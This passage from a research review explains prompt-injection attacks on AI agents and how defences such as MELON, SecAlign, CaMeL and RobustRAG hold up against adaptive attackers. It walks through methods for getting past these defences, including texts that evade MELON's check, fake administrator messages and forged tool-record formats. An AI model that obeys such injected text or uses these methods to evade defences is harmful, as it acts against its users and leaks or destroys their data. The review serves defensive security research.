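The testers then took five of the attackers' goals, including running a malicious program and sending phishing emails, and ran each attack 25 times without changing it. The average success rate was 57 per cent for a single attempt and 80 per cent when one success in 25 attempts was enough. If every case had a 57 per cent chance on every attempt, almost all would have succeeded at least once, since 0.43²⁵ is less than one in a billion. So the attack must have succeeded easily in some cases and hardly ever in others. Repeating the same text mostly helps in cases where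 it already works some of the time, and the attacker needs a different text for the rest.

### A defence that runs the agent twice

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the idea that a hijacked agent's actions depend mostly on the attacker's text and little on the user's request. It runs the agent normally, then again with the same tool outputs but a neutral request, such as to summarise them, in place of the user's. If the tool outputs are harmless, the agent has no reason to call tools in the second run. If both runs produce a similar tool call, an instruction in the tool outputs probably caused it, and MELON stops the agent.

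MELON's designers decided against raising an alarm at any tool call in the second run, because many injections cause a call there without distracting the agent from the user's task. Stopping the agent in those cases would needlessly interrupt useful work. Combined with a prompting defence, MELON cut the success rate of known attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32 per cent.

But the attacker's text is present in both runs, so it can affect the check as well as the agent. Let a be the chance that the agent makes the harmful call in the normal run, and b the chance that the second run then contains a matching call. The attack succeeds with probability

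a(1 − b)

In an invented example, a text that works 90 per cent of the time in either run succeeds in only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of cases. A text that works 80 per cent of the time on the user's task but only 10 per cent of the time during a summary succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, so it is eight times as likely to get past MELON even though it works less often in both runs.

The search attack found texts of this kind without being told about the defence. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, it succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON, it soon wrote instructions that applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and the rate rose to 95 per cent. The attacker needed only a rough idea of what the agent is asked to do in the second run. It didn't need to see the agent's internal inputs, which MELON's designers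 had assumed were hidden from attackers.

MELON still made it harder for people to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. In a contest on one office task, 11.1 per cent of the texts submitted against that model succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. Against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON, at 2.4 per cent compared with 1.9 per cent without it.

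### People and automated search

The human contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. People succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as a success if any participant managed it, while the search ran once. If each of 200 people had a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

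A larger contest produced a similar result. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers an event run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely.

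Human attackers may since have lost their lead. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that human attacks from Gray Swan's arena succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these were replays of attacks written for other models, so the test was fixed. People who could watch the new models and adjust their attacks might do better.

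Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and copy from one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Because the call was harmless, a model's reluctance to do obvious harm couldn't be mistaken for an ability to ignore injected instructions. The strongest versions of the attacker could hijack every model tested, and more capable attacking models did better. The researchers had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results don't describe Google's complete products. OpenAI has also trained its own attackers on a large scale.

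### Graders that miscount

An automated attack optimises whatever the grader measures. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker was rewarded for making a target phrase more likely, and it learned to repeat a string many times because models tend to continue repetitions. This raised its score but gave no useful information about the defence. The models that judge whether an answer is harmful can also be fooled.

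Nasr and colleagues checked every reported success by hand. This removes false successes but can't reveal successful attacks that the grader missed. AgentDojo grades with ordinary code, which also made mistakes in the human contest, where participants could appeal to human judges.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, measured the error in another common test, which counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the reply. If the word is "cat", a reply containing "indicate" counts. Of 1,024 replies they read themselves, this test wrongly counted 67 as successes. A stricter test, which required all nine judgements by three language models to agree, made no mistakes on the same replies.

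### Budget, feedback and comparability

Few real attackers would use 800 attempts and a leading model's time on one email. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had already objected, in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, that researchers study powerful algorithms while real attackers use simple tactics. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume a well-equipped attacker, and a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing isn't comparable to encryption, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has.

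Their results also suggest that the large budget mattered less than it seems. When the search succeeded, the median number of attempts ranged from 13 (for example, for MELON on Llama 3.3 70B) to 110 (for MELON on GPT-5 Mini), and progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. Still, a defence that forces attackers to try ten times as often may be worth having. The researchers agree in the case of filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attacks.

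The attackers also received unusually detailed feedback. The search attack used the agent's outputs and, for filters, the detector's confidence score. An outsider who sends an email would not get this feedback. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should assume the attacker knows the system's design, and point out that human attackers succeeded with limited information. Those attackers didn't know which defence they faced, but they could watch the agent work.

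*CoER* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much feedback helps an attacker. A trained attacker with up to three injections succeeded in 38.75 per cent of 1,187 cases when it could see earlier attempts and their effects, and in 29.57 per cent when it could see neither. It therefore kept about three quarters of its success without feedback, though the target was an undefended model. A wrong guess about the target can also make an outsider's attack much less effective. When Debenedetti and colleagues addressed their message to the wrong model, its success rate fell from 45.8 to 23.7 per cent.

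Critics can also object that the results aren't comparable across defences, since the models, tasks and attacks differ. Nasr and colleagues agree, and say they meant to show that current tests mislead, not to rank the defences. Later retests found the same kind of gap, but with very different figures. In *AutoDojo* (2026), where each attack had a much smaller budget, the best one succeeded against PIGuard in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent in the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50 per cent of the time.

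### Newer defences under the same kind of attack

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that checks what caused each tool call, and tests it on 61 AgentDojo scenarios using an adapted version of Nasr and colleagues' attack. Allowing 500 attempts instead of 200 made the attack more successful against older defences but not against AttriGuard.

Chen and colleagues improved on Meta SecAlign by changing its training, which had used simple fixed injections. That training also discouraged the model from straying far from its original behaviour on inputs containing an injection, even though that behaviour was to obey the injection. The new method instead compares the model's behaviour with the original model's behaviour on the same input without the injection. It also trains on much stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts against the model at that point in training. Training on such attacks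 follows the approach that had held up best for images.

They made these attacks against a small Llama model and reused them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. An attacker using the same kind of search, with 800 attempts per scenario, then succeeded in 8.8 per cent of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The rate was 78.8 per cent when the same model was trained with Meta SecAlign's method and 81.3 per cent when it had neither kind of training. All three versions also repeated the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does. The model trained on these attacks did about as well as before on ordinary tasks.

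The search adjusted its texts to the new model's replies, but nobody redesigned the search itself to exploit the new training. Chen and colleagues used the same attacking model as the 2025 retest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't try a team of agents like the one Kurakin and colleagues built.

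## OpenAI's trained attackers: Atlas and GPT-Red

Chen and colleagues trained their model on attacks from a fixed search method, but OpenAI also trains the attacker. In December 2025 it described an attacker built to test the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and in July 2026 it described GPT-Red, a more general attacker that it used in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained both attackers with reinforcement learning, which needs no gradients from the system under attack.

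### Learning from outcomes alone

Training makes a reinforcement-learning attacker more likely to write texts like those that scored well, as with Confundo's generator and the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained. Let π(x|θ) be the probability that an attacker with adjustable parameters θ writes the text x. Training tries to raise the average success rate of its texts:

V(θ) = Σ π(x|θ)·J(x)

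Since J(x) doesn't depend on θ, the gradient is

∇V(θ) = E[R·∇log π(x|θ)]

R is the reward from one run, such as 1 if the agent does what the attacker wants and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer differentiates only the attacker's probability of writing the text, which is easy to calculate. The target can contain any number of searches, cutoffs and tool calls, because the trainer only has to run it and score the outcome. If each run starts with the user's request and includes the search stage, a page that the search never finds gets no reward. The attacker then learns to get its text retrieved and to influence the model, so training covers both the context term and the response term.

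The method learns slowly when success is rare. If one text in 1,000 succeeds, a batch of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no successes, and the estimated gradient is then zero. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, give partial credit for how far the agent gets through a known sequence of harmful tool calls, so an attack that fails at the last step still scores better than one the agent ignores. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their attacker succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the best automated alternative. Other researchers start with easily fooled targets and move on to more resistant ones.

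### The Atlas attacker

The agent in Atlas reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to hijack this agent. While writing an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can revise and test the draft several times before committing to a final version. Even a failed draft is useful because the record may show, for example, that the agent noticed the instruction but treated it as unrelated to the task.

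OpenAI doesn't show users this reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders. The company wants that advantage because it hopes to find attacks before anyone else does. But an outsider who made the same number of attempts would probably succeed less often.

In OpenAI's published example, the attacker puts a hostile email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent reads the email and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker could also steer the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users. It published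 no success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

### How GPT-Red trains

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In each round, the training program picks a task, a defender model and a place for the attack, typically the result of one tool call. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a directory. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original tool result. It saves a draft attack in a file and calls a query tool, which inserts the draft, runs the defender and reports what happened, often including the probabilities the defender gave to possible tokens. GPT-Red can also write programs that generate and vary attacks. In one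 exercise, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the possibilities into groups and asking questions that ruled some out.

GPT-Red then submits a final text, and only this text counts towards its reward. Software and language models check that the text obeys the rules, such as a length limit or the format of the tool's normal output, and an invalid attack earns zero. Without these checks, GPT-Red could learn to succeed by changing things that a real attacker couldn't touch, such as the user's instruction file. When it replaces an image in a document, the new image must keep the facts that the user asked about, so that the defender can still complete the user's task.

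The defender earns its reward by ignoring the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Both models learn from the result. When the defender learns to resist one strategy, GPT-Red's success rate falls until it finds another.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many models. In one run with nine fixed defenders, the attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. In a separate experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning became more resistant than those trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker had the query tool.

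### Tests against people and unfamiliar systems

Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from the public Gray Swan contest to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which CAISI also reported on. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of that action.

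With GPT-5.1 as the target, an ordinary GPT-5.5 that couldn't query the target did about as well as people on average. It did better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did much better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people might find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The counting method may also favour GPT-Red. The contest's published success rates count people's early drafts as attempts, but GPT-Red's practice queries don't count towards its rate. If the human figure in the comparison follows the contest's method, this difference explains some of the gap.

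GPT-5.1 was also vulnerable to attackers that need far fewer resources. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PIMiner, which keeps written notes on strategies that have worked instead of training the attacking model. Using about ten queries per scenario, PIMiner hijacked GPT-5.1 in 13 of 21 test scenarios from the same contest.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red's messages included fake information that made them appear to come from an administrator.

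In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

Wang and colleagues note that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly against models they haven't trained against. Training against many defenders seems to have reduced this problem for GPT-Red, but few organisations could afford to do the same. All the measured comparisons use OpenAI's own models, so they don't show how well GPT-Red would do against Claude or Gemini.

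### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then tested the model on material kept out of training. For example, they used the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks for training and the stronger half for testing.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, task collections and a whole domain kept out of training | 50–89%, depending on the set |
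| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Over 96% |
| Replayed human attacks from the contest | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Fake reasoning in a direct attack | 95.9% (5.2% for GPT-5.1) |

In the last test, the hostile text imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model continues as if it had already decided to comply. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct attacks (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, so comparisons between recent models don't isolate its effect.

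OpenAI trained both the attacker and the defender, and it reports the results. GPT-5.6 resisted over 96 per cent of attacks in a test against GPT-Red, whose attacks had helped to train it. The model may have become good at resisting prompt injection in general, or it may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. Another test used human-written attacks, but it replayed fixed texts that had been written against older models. Resistance to new attacks from an adaptive attacker that OpenAI had never trained against would be stronger evidence. GPT-Red's code doesn't appear to be public, so other researchers can't easily use it to check the results.

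Outside testers also looked for gaps, according to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and planned to continue automated testing after release. That search tested a different weakness from the one exploited by hostile text in a web page or email. These results don't cover GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released.

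### Text that always reaches the model

GPT-Red usually edits one tool result at a place the training program has already chosen, and the defender resumes from there. As in AgentDojo, only the steps after the agent reads the text run live. If GPT-Red rewrites a web page in a list of search results, nothing checks whether the search would have returned the rewritten page. The contest's scenarios have the same limit, and OpenAI describes the Atlas simulator as showing what the agent would do "if it encountered the injection".

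This affects what the attacker learns. In the invented hotel example, the strongest edit succeeds in 20 per cent of full runs and a milder one in about 31 per cent. Suppose an attacker starts out writing each edit equally often. If it trains on the whole system, the milder edit earns more reward on average. If the training program instead puts the page straight into the context, the strongest edit earns more, because it succeeds 100 per cent of the time and the milder one 62.5 per cent. The same learning method then produces a worse attacker for the real system, and a defender trained against that attacker practises mostly on texts that would seldom reach the context.

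The problem is greatest for web search, where a hostile page competes with many others. An agent that has to summarise all unread emails will probably read the attacker's, and the vending-machine agent reads the messages customers send it. In such cases, placing the text directly in the agent's context changes little. Fixing the place in advance can also make an attack look weaker than it is, since a real attacker may have several places to choose from.

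### MUZZLE chooses where to put the text

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice for agents that use websites. It first runs the agent on the user's task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It ranks these places by how visible they are to the agent, whether an ordinary user could write there and how much text would fit. It then puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder appears in the context.

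To save time, MUZZLE tests its drafts on the model alone, keeping the context around the placeholder fixed. Once a draft works, MUZZLE puts it on the website and runs the agent again from the beginning. If the attack fails, a judge model identifies the cause from the record of the run. MUZZLE rewrites the text if the agent saw it but didn't act on it, and tries another place if the text was cut short or never reached the model.

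Where the attacker placed the attack made a large difference on a simulated discussion forum. Attacks in new posts mostly failed because other posts quickly buried them before the agent could see them. Attacks in replies to existing posts worked much better. A test that put the new post straight into the agent's context would not have shown this.

MUZZLE found 44 successful attacks across four web applications. In its main set of 55 runs, with GPT-4o controlling the agent, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 and completed it in 18. For instance, it often tried to set up a connection that would leak data from a software project, but never completed the long form this required. In two of five runs, a reply to a classified ad led the agent to log in to a separate database and delete a table.

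Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attacks with fixed, hand-written ones from an earlier benchmark. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the fixed ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from placing the attacks better, because MUZZLE also adapted their wording.

These tests are closer to end-to-end than GPT-Red's, but the agent went directly to a known website, so the attacker's text didn't have to rank in a web search. MUZZLE also had access to the user's task while it developed the attack. The tests targeted older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the agents had no special defences against prompt injection.

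### Breaking a system often and breaking it in many ways

A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. In the public contest, only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, yet people hijacked it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5 per cent, and people hijacked it in all 37. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks.

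*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found a similar difference. It adapted two automated attacks and tested them against three models on 80 pairs, each made up of a user task and an attacker's goal. TAP, which Yin and colleagues had also tested on product descriptions, was the more successful attack. Against GPT-5, it succeeded in 4.5 per cent of trials when it wrote a separate text for each pair and 4.7 per cent when it wrote one reusable text. But the separate texts worked at least once on about 14 per cent of pairs, and the reusable ones on 30 per cent.

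The result also depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer, the success rate of the reusable texts against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent. Some attacks failed because the writer model refused to help, and occasionally it wrote a text that warned the target about the attack. Such failures are not evidence that the target can resist attacks, because they result from the writer model's reluctance.

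Replaying attacks collected from weak models can also make a stronger model look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues measured the uneven transfer that CAISI described. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, so the contest wasn't fully independent of the companies it tested.

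Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured variety directly, using a list of 34 techniques for building an injection, such as claiming authority, switching language or imitating a system message. Their attacker, AutoPI, writes an injection for each of the list's 132 subtypes and revises those that fail. It can also skip the list and keep refining one known attack. The table compares both versions with two trained attackers on AgentDojo, all against Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates come from runs with the same limit on each attacker's total computing, including training, but some of the technique counts come from longer runs.

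| Attacker | Scenarios with a successful attack | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill (reinforcement learning) | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the version of AutoPI that worked through the list, but used far fewer techniques. Over 99 per cent of its successful texts included a claim to some kind of authority. AutoPI has an advantage on variety because it writes its attacks from the same list the researchers use to score them. When the researchers compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

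None of the attackers succeeded in more than 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI used a mid-sized open model to write its attacks, so a stronger one might have done better. The benchmark also fixed where the attacker's text went, and the researchers didn't test GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them, so nobody can yet compare GPT-Red with the other attackers on variety.

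Even a strong general search can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood up to 150 adaptive attempts in 60 per cent of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one technique, imitating a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood the attacks in only 36 per cent. The broader search could have used that technique but evidently didn't explore it fully.

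Training a model on attacks that lack variety can also make it more vulnerable. In another experiment they cite, researchers added attacks that mostly followed two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. OpenAI's tests on new attacks and tasks could reveal a similar effect in GPT-5.6, but only for the kinds of attack they include.

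## CaMeL and RobustRAG: limiting what hostile text can change

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 cover only the attacks somebody tried. Developers can get a different kind of assurance by building a system so that hostile text can't affect certain decisions. This assurance covers every text x an attacker could write, provided that its assumptions hold and the code matches the design.

CaMeL applies this idea to agents that use tools, and RobustRAG (2024) applies it to systems that answer from retrieved passages. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, some of whom also built AgentDojo, presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

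### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting in Google Drive and email a summary to a named colleague (adapted from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Someone has planted an instruction in the notes to send them to an outsider. An ordinary agent reads the notes before deciding what to do next, so the instruction can affect its decision.

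CaMeL divides the work between two models, as the programmer Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. Before anything opens the notes, it writes a short Python program that fetches them, has a second model summarise them, and emails the summary to the colleague. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program. The second model reads the notes but can't call any tools, and its summary goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.

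The planted instruction may fool the second model. But the program contains only one email step, and the recipient came from the user, so the assistant sends nothing to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information. If the attacker's goal requires a tool call that the plan doesn't contain, J(x) is zero for every x.

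The plan alone doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the user had asked the assistant to email whoever chaired the meeting, the program would have to take the address from the notes, where an attacker could have changed it. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the call, its inputs and their labels against a rule that allows or denies the call. A rule might forbid emailing private notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

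Garby, Gordon and Sands formalize this reasoning in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), using a small programming language that can describe agents like CaMeL. If the labels are right, changing untrusted data can't change any value that passes a test for being trusted.

### False content inside permitted data

Hostile data can still affect which of the plan's existing steps run. If the program emails a manager whenever the notes mention a missed deadline, an attacker can trigger that email by making up a missed deadline in the notes. Researchers call this branch steering, and it doesn't violate control-flow integrity.

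False content can also do harm within a step that the user wanted. The summary might report a decision that nobody made, and the colleague might act on it. A shopping assistant built this way could still recommend a hotel because of false claims on the hotel's page.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version, in which the attacker writes text that imitates the format of a tool's records. The model may then mistake part of one email's body for a separate email from a trusted sender. The agent continues with the user's task but has false information about who wrote what.

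The researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 running the agent. Without a special defence, 49.1 per cent succeeded, compared with 0.2 per cent of 935 ordinary injected instructions. CaMeL's two-model design without data rules cut the figure to 25.0 per cent. Adding the rules reduced it only to 23.1 per cent, because a bug in the code removed the "untrusted" label when the second model extracted a value. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's branches, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent without CaMeL.

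### The cost in completed tasks

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with CaMeL and 12 others on four benchmarks. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 for the DTap benchmark and on the older GPT-4.1 for the other three. The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Benchmark | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
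|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.2% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 19.0% | 77.8% | 44.8% |
| DTap | 38.7% | 28.4% | 80.7% | 68.7% |

AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plans in response to what it finds, and the agent completed none of them with CaMeL. The low attack success rate on AgentDyn may partly reflect this inability to finish tasks.

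On DTap, CaMeL stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This may be partly because some of DTap's attacks are in tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planning model reads as trusted information, though Du and colleagues don't analyse CaMeL's failures.

Most of the lost tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined failed because the agent had committed to a plan too early. In some cases, the program lacked a step because the need for it became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, the agent couldn't get data for the requested dates, so it used data for nearby dates and the program continued anyway.

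More capable models write better plans. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### A guarantee that stops at the next agent

These AssetOpsBench tests used teams of agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a team can be vulnerable even if every member is secure. In their example, a user asks the team to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the records from a database, a coordinator has them summarised, and a third agent sends the message. A hostile entry in the database contains an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

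The database agent and the coordinator both follow their plans. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats the whole request as trusted user input. The messaging agent therefore plans an extra email to the outsider. An agent that saved outside text to its memory and later read it as trusted would have the same weakness.

The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, any such team that uses a tool with untrusted output has some request for which hostile data can change the plan. Its solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

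The test used a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own copy, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so its results couldn't show any difference between the three designs, although the proof shows that separate copies leave a gap.

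### RobustRAG: one answer from each passage

In the layered defence that Mohanty and colleagues tested, three models voted on the answer, but all three had read the same poisoned documents. RobustRAG instead uses a single model and gives it one passage at a time, so a hostile passage can affect only one vote. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

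Suppose a hotel has an airport shuttle, and a travel assistant retrieves ten passages to check. The model answers from each passage separately, saying yes for seven, no for two, and that it can't tell for one. If an attacker replaces two of the seven with hostile passages, the right answer still wins 5 to 4, but if the attacker replaces three, it loses 4 to 5. Each hostile passage controls only one vote, however persuasive it is and whatever instructions it contains.

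An attacker who adds new pages, rather than altering existing ones, pushes the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten. To allow for k′ hostile pages, Xiang and colleagues ignore the bottom k′ of the original passages and count the votes from the rest. If the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes, k′ hostile passages cannot change the result. In the example, if the two lowest passages both support the right answer, the others split 5 to 2. That is a lead of three, so the answer is safe against two hostile pages.

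Counting votes is harder when the model writes free text, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers, keeps the common ones, and has the model write a final answer from those alone. Suppose a word must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and one passage is hostile. A word in at least three honest answers always stays, a word in two stays only if the attacker adds it to the hostile answer, and a word in fewer than two is always dropped. The researchers generate the final answer for every set of words the attacker could produce, and record the worst one.

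Xiang and colleagues tested this version with Mistral 7B on 100 short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, with ten passages per question. Without an attack, the system answered 71 per cent correctly. With one hostile passage, they could guarantee a correct answer to 38 per cent of the questions. When they actually attacked the system, once with prompt injection and once with PoisonedRAG, it answered 72 per cent correctly each time.

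The worst that any attacker could do with one passage therefore lies between 38 and 72 per cent. The proof sets the lower limit, which a better method of proof might raise, and the failed attacks set the upper limit, which a stronger attack might bring down.

The guarantee covers only the questions in the test. It can't show whether a live system's answer to a new question is safe, because the calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer, and the system can't verify that it has either.

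RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as an ordinary system. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) points out that RobustRAG's keyword filter often discards good content along with the bad, and that reading passages separately doesn't work for questions that need facts from several of them.

### When the attacker controls most of the passages

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the number of hostile passages is limited. Xiang and colleagues think a small number is realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. RobustRAG could not guarantee anything when five of the ten passages were hostile.

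This assumption fails when an attacker supplies most of the search results. In Zou and colleagues' main test of PoisonedRAG, nearly all the retrieved documents were false, so a vote would have favoured the attacker. An attacker could achieve the same effect with several apparently independent websites on a topic that few legitimate pages cover.

Let N be the number of hostile passages that the search stage returns. If a question has a guarantee against k′ of them, then

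chance of a wrong answer ≤ P(N > k′)

The proof gives no information about the right-hand side, so a red team has to estimate it with an end-to-end test of how many hostile pages an attacker can get into the top ten.

Poisoning attacks also succeed less often when the collection contains more texts with correct answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added such texts to the Natural Questions collection in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. PoisonedRAG's success rate against an ordinary system fell from 62 to 11 per cent of questions. The added texts helped less against one version of CorruptRAG, whose success rate fell from 88 to 50 per cent.

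*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank, assuming that high positions are harder for an attacker to reach. Like RobustRAG, it answers from each document separately, but it then uses another model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and gives the whole set to the answering model. The model can then combine facts from several documents, which RobustRAG prevents.

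Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, the chance of choosing any of them becomes very small as the number of documents grows. But the proof also requires an accurate contradiction detector. With ten documents, two of them hostile, the proof holds only if the detector wrongly finds a contradiction in at most about 6 per cent of pairs of honest answers. With 50 documents, ten of them hostile, the limit is about 1 per cent. The detector they used was about 91 per cent accurate on standard tests and 70 per cent accurate on deliberately difficult ones. These results suggest that the proof's conditions may be hard to meet, although the tests don't directly measure the error rates in the proof.

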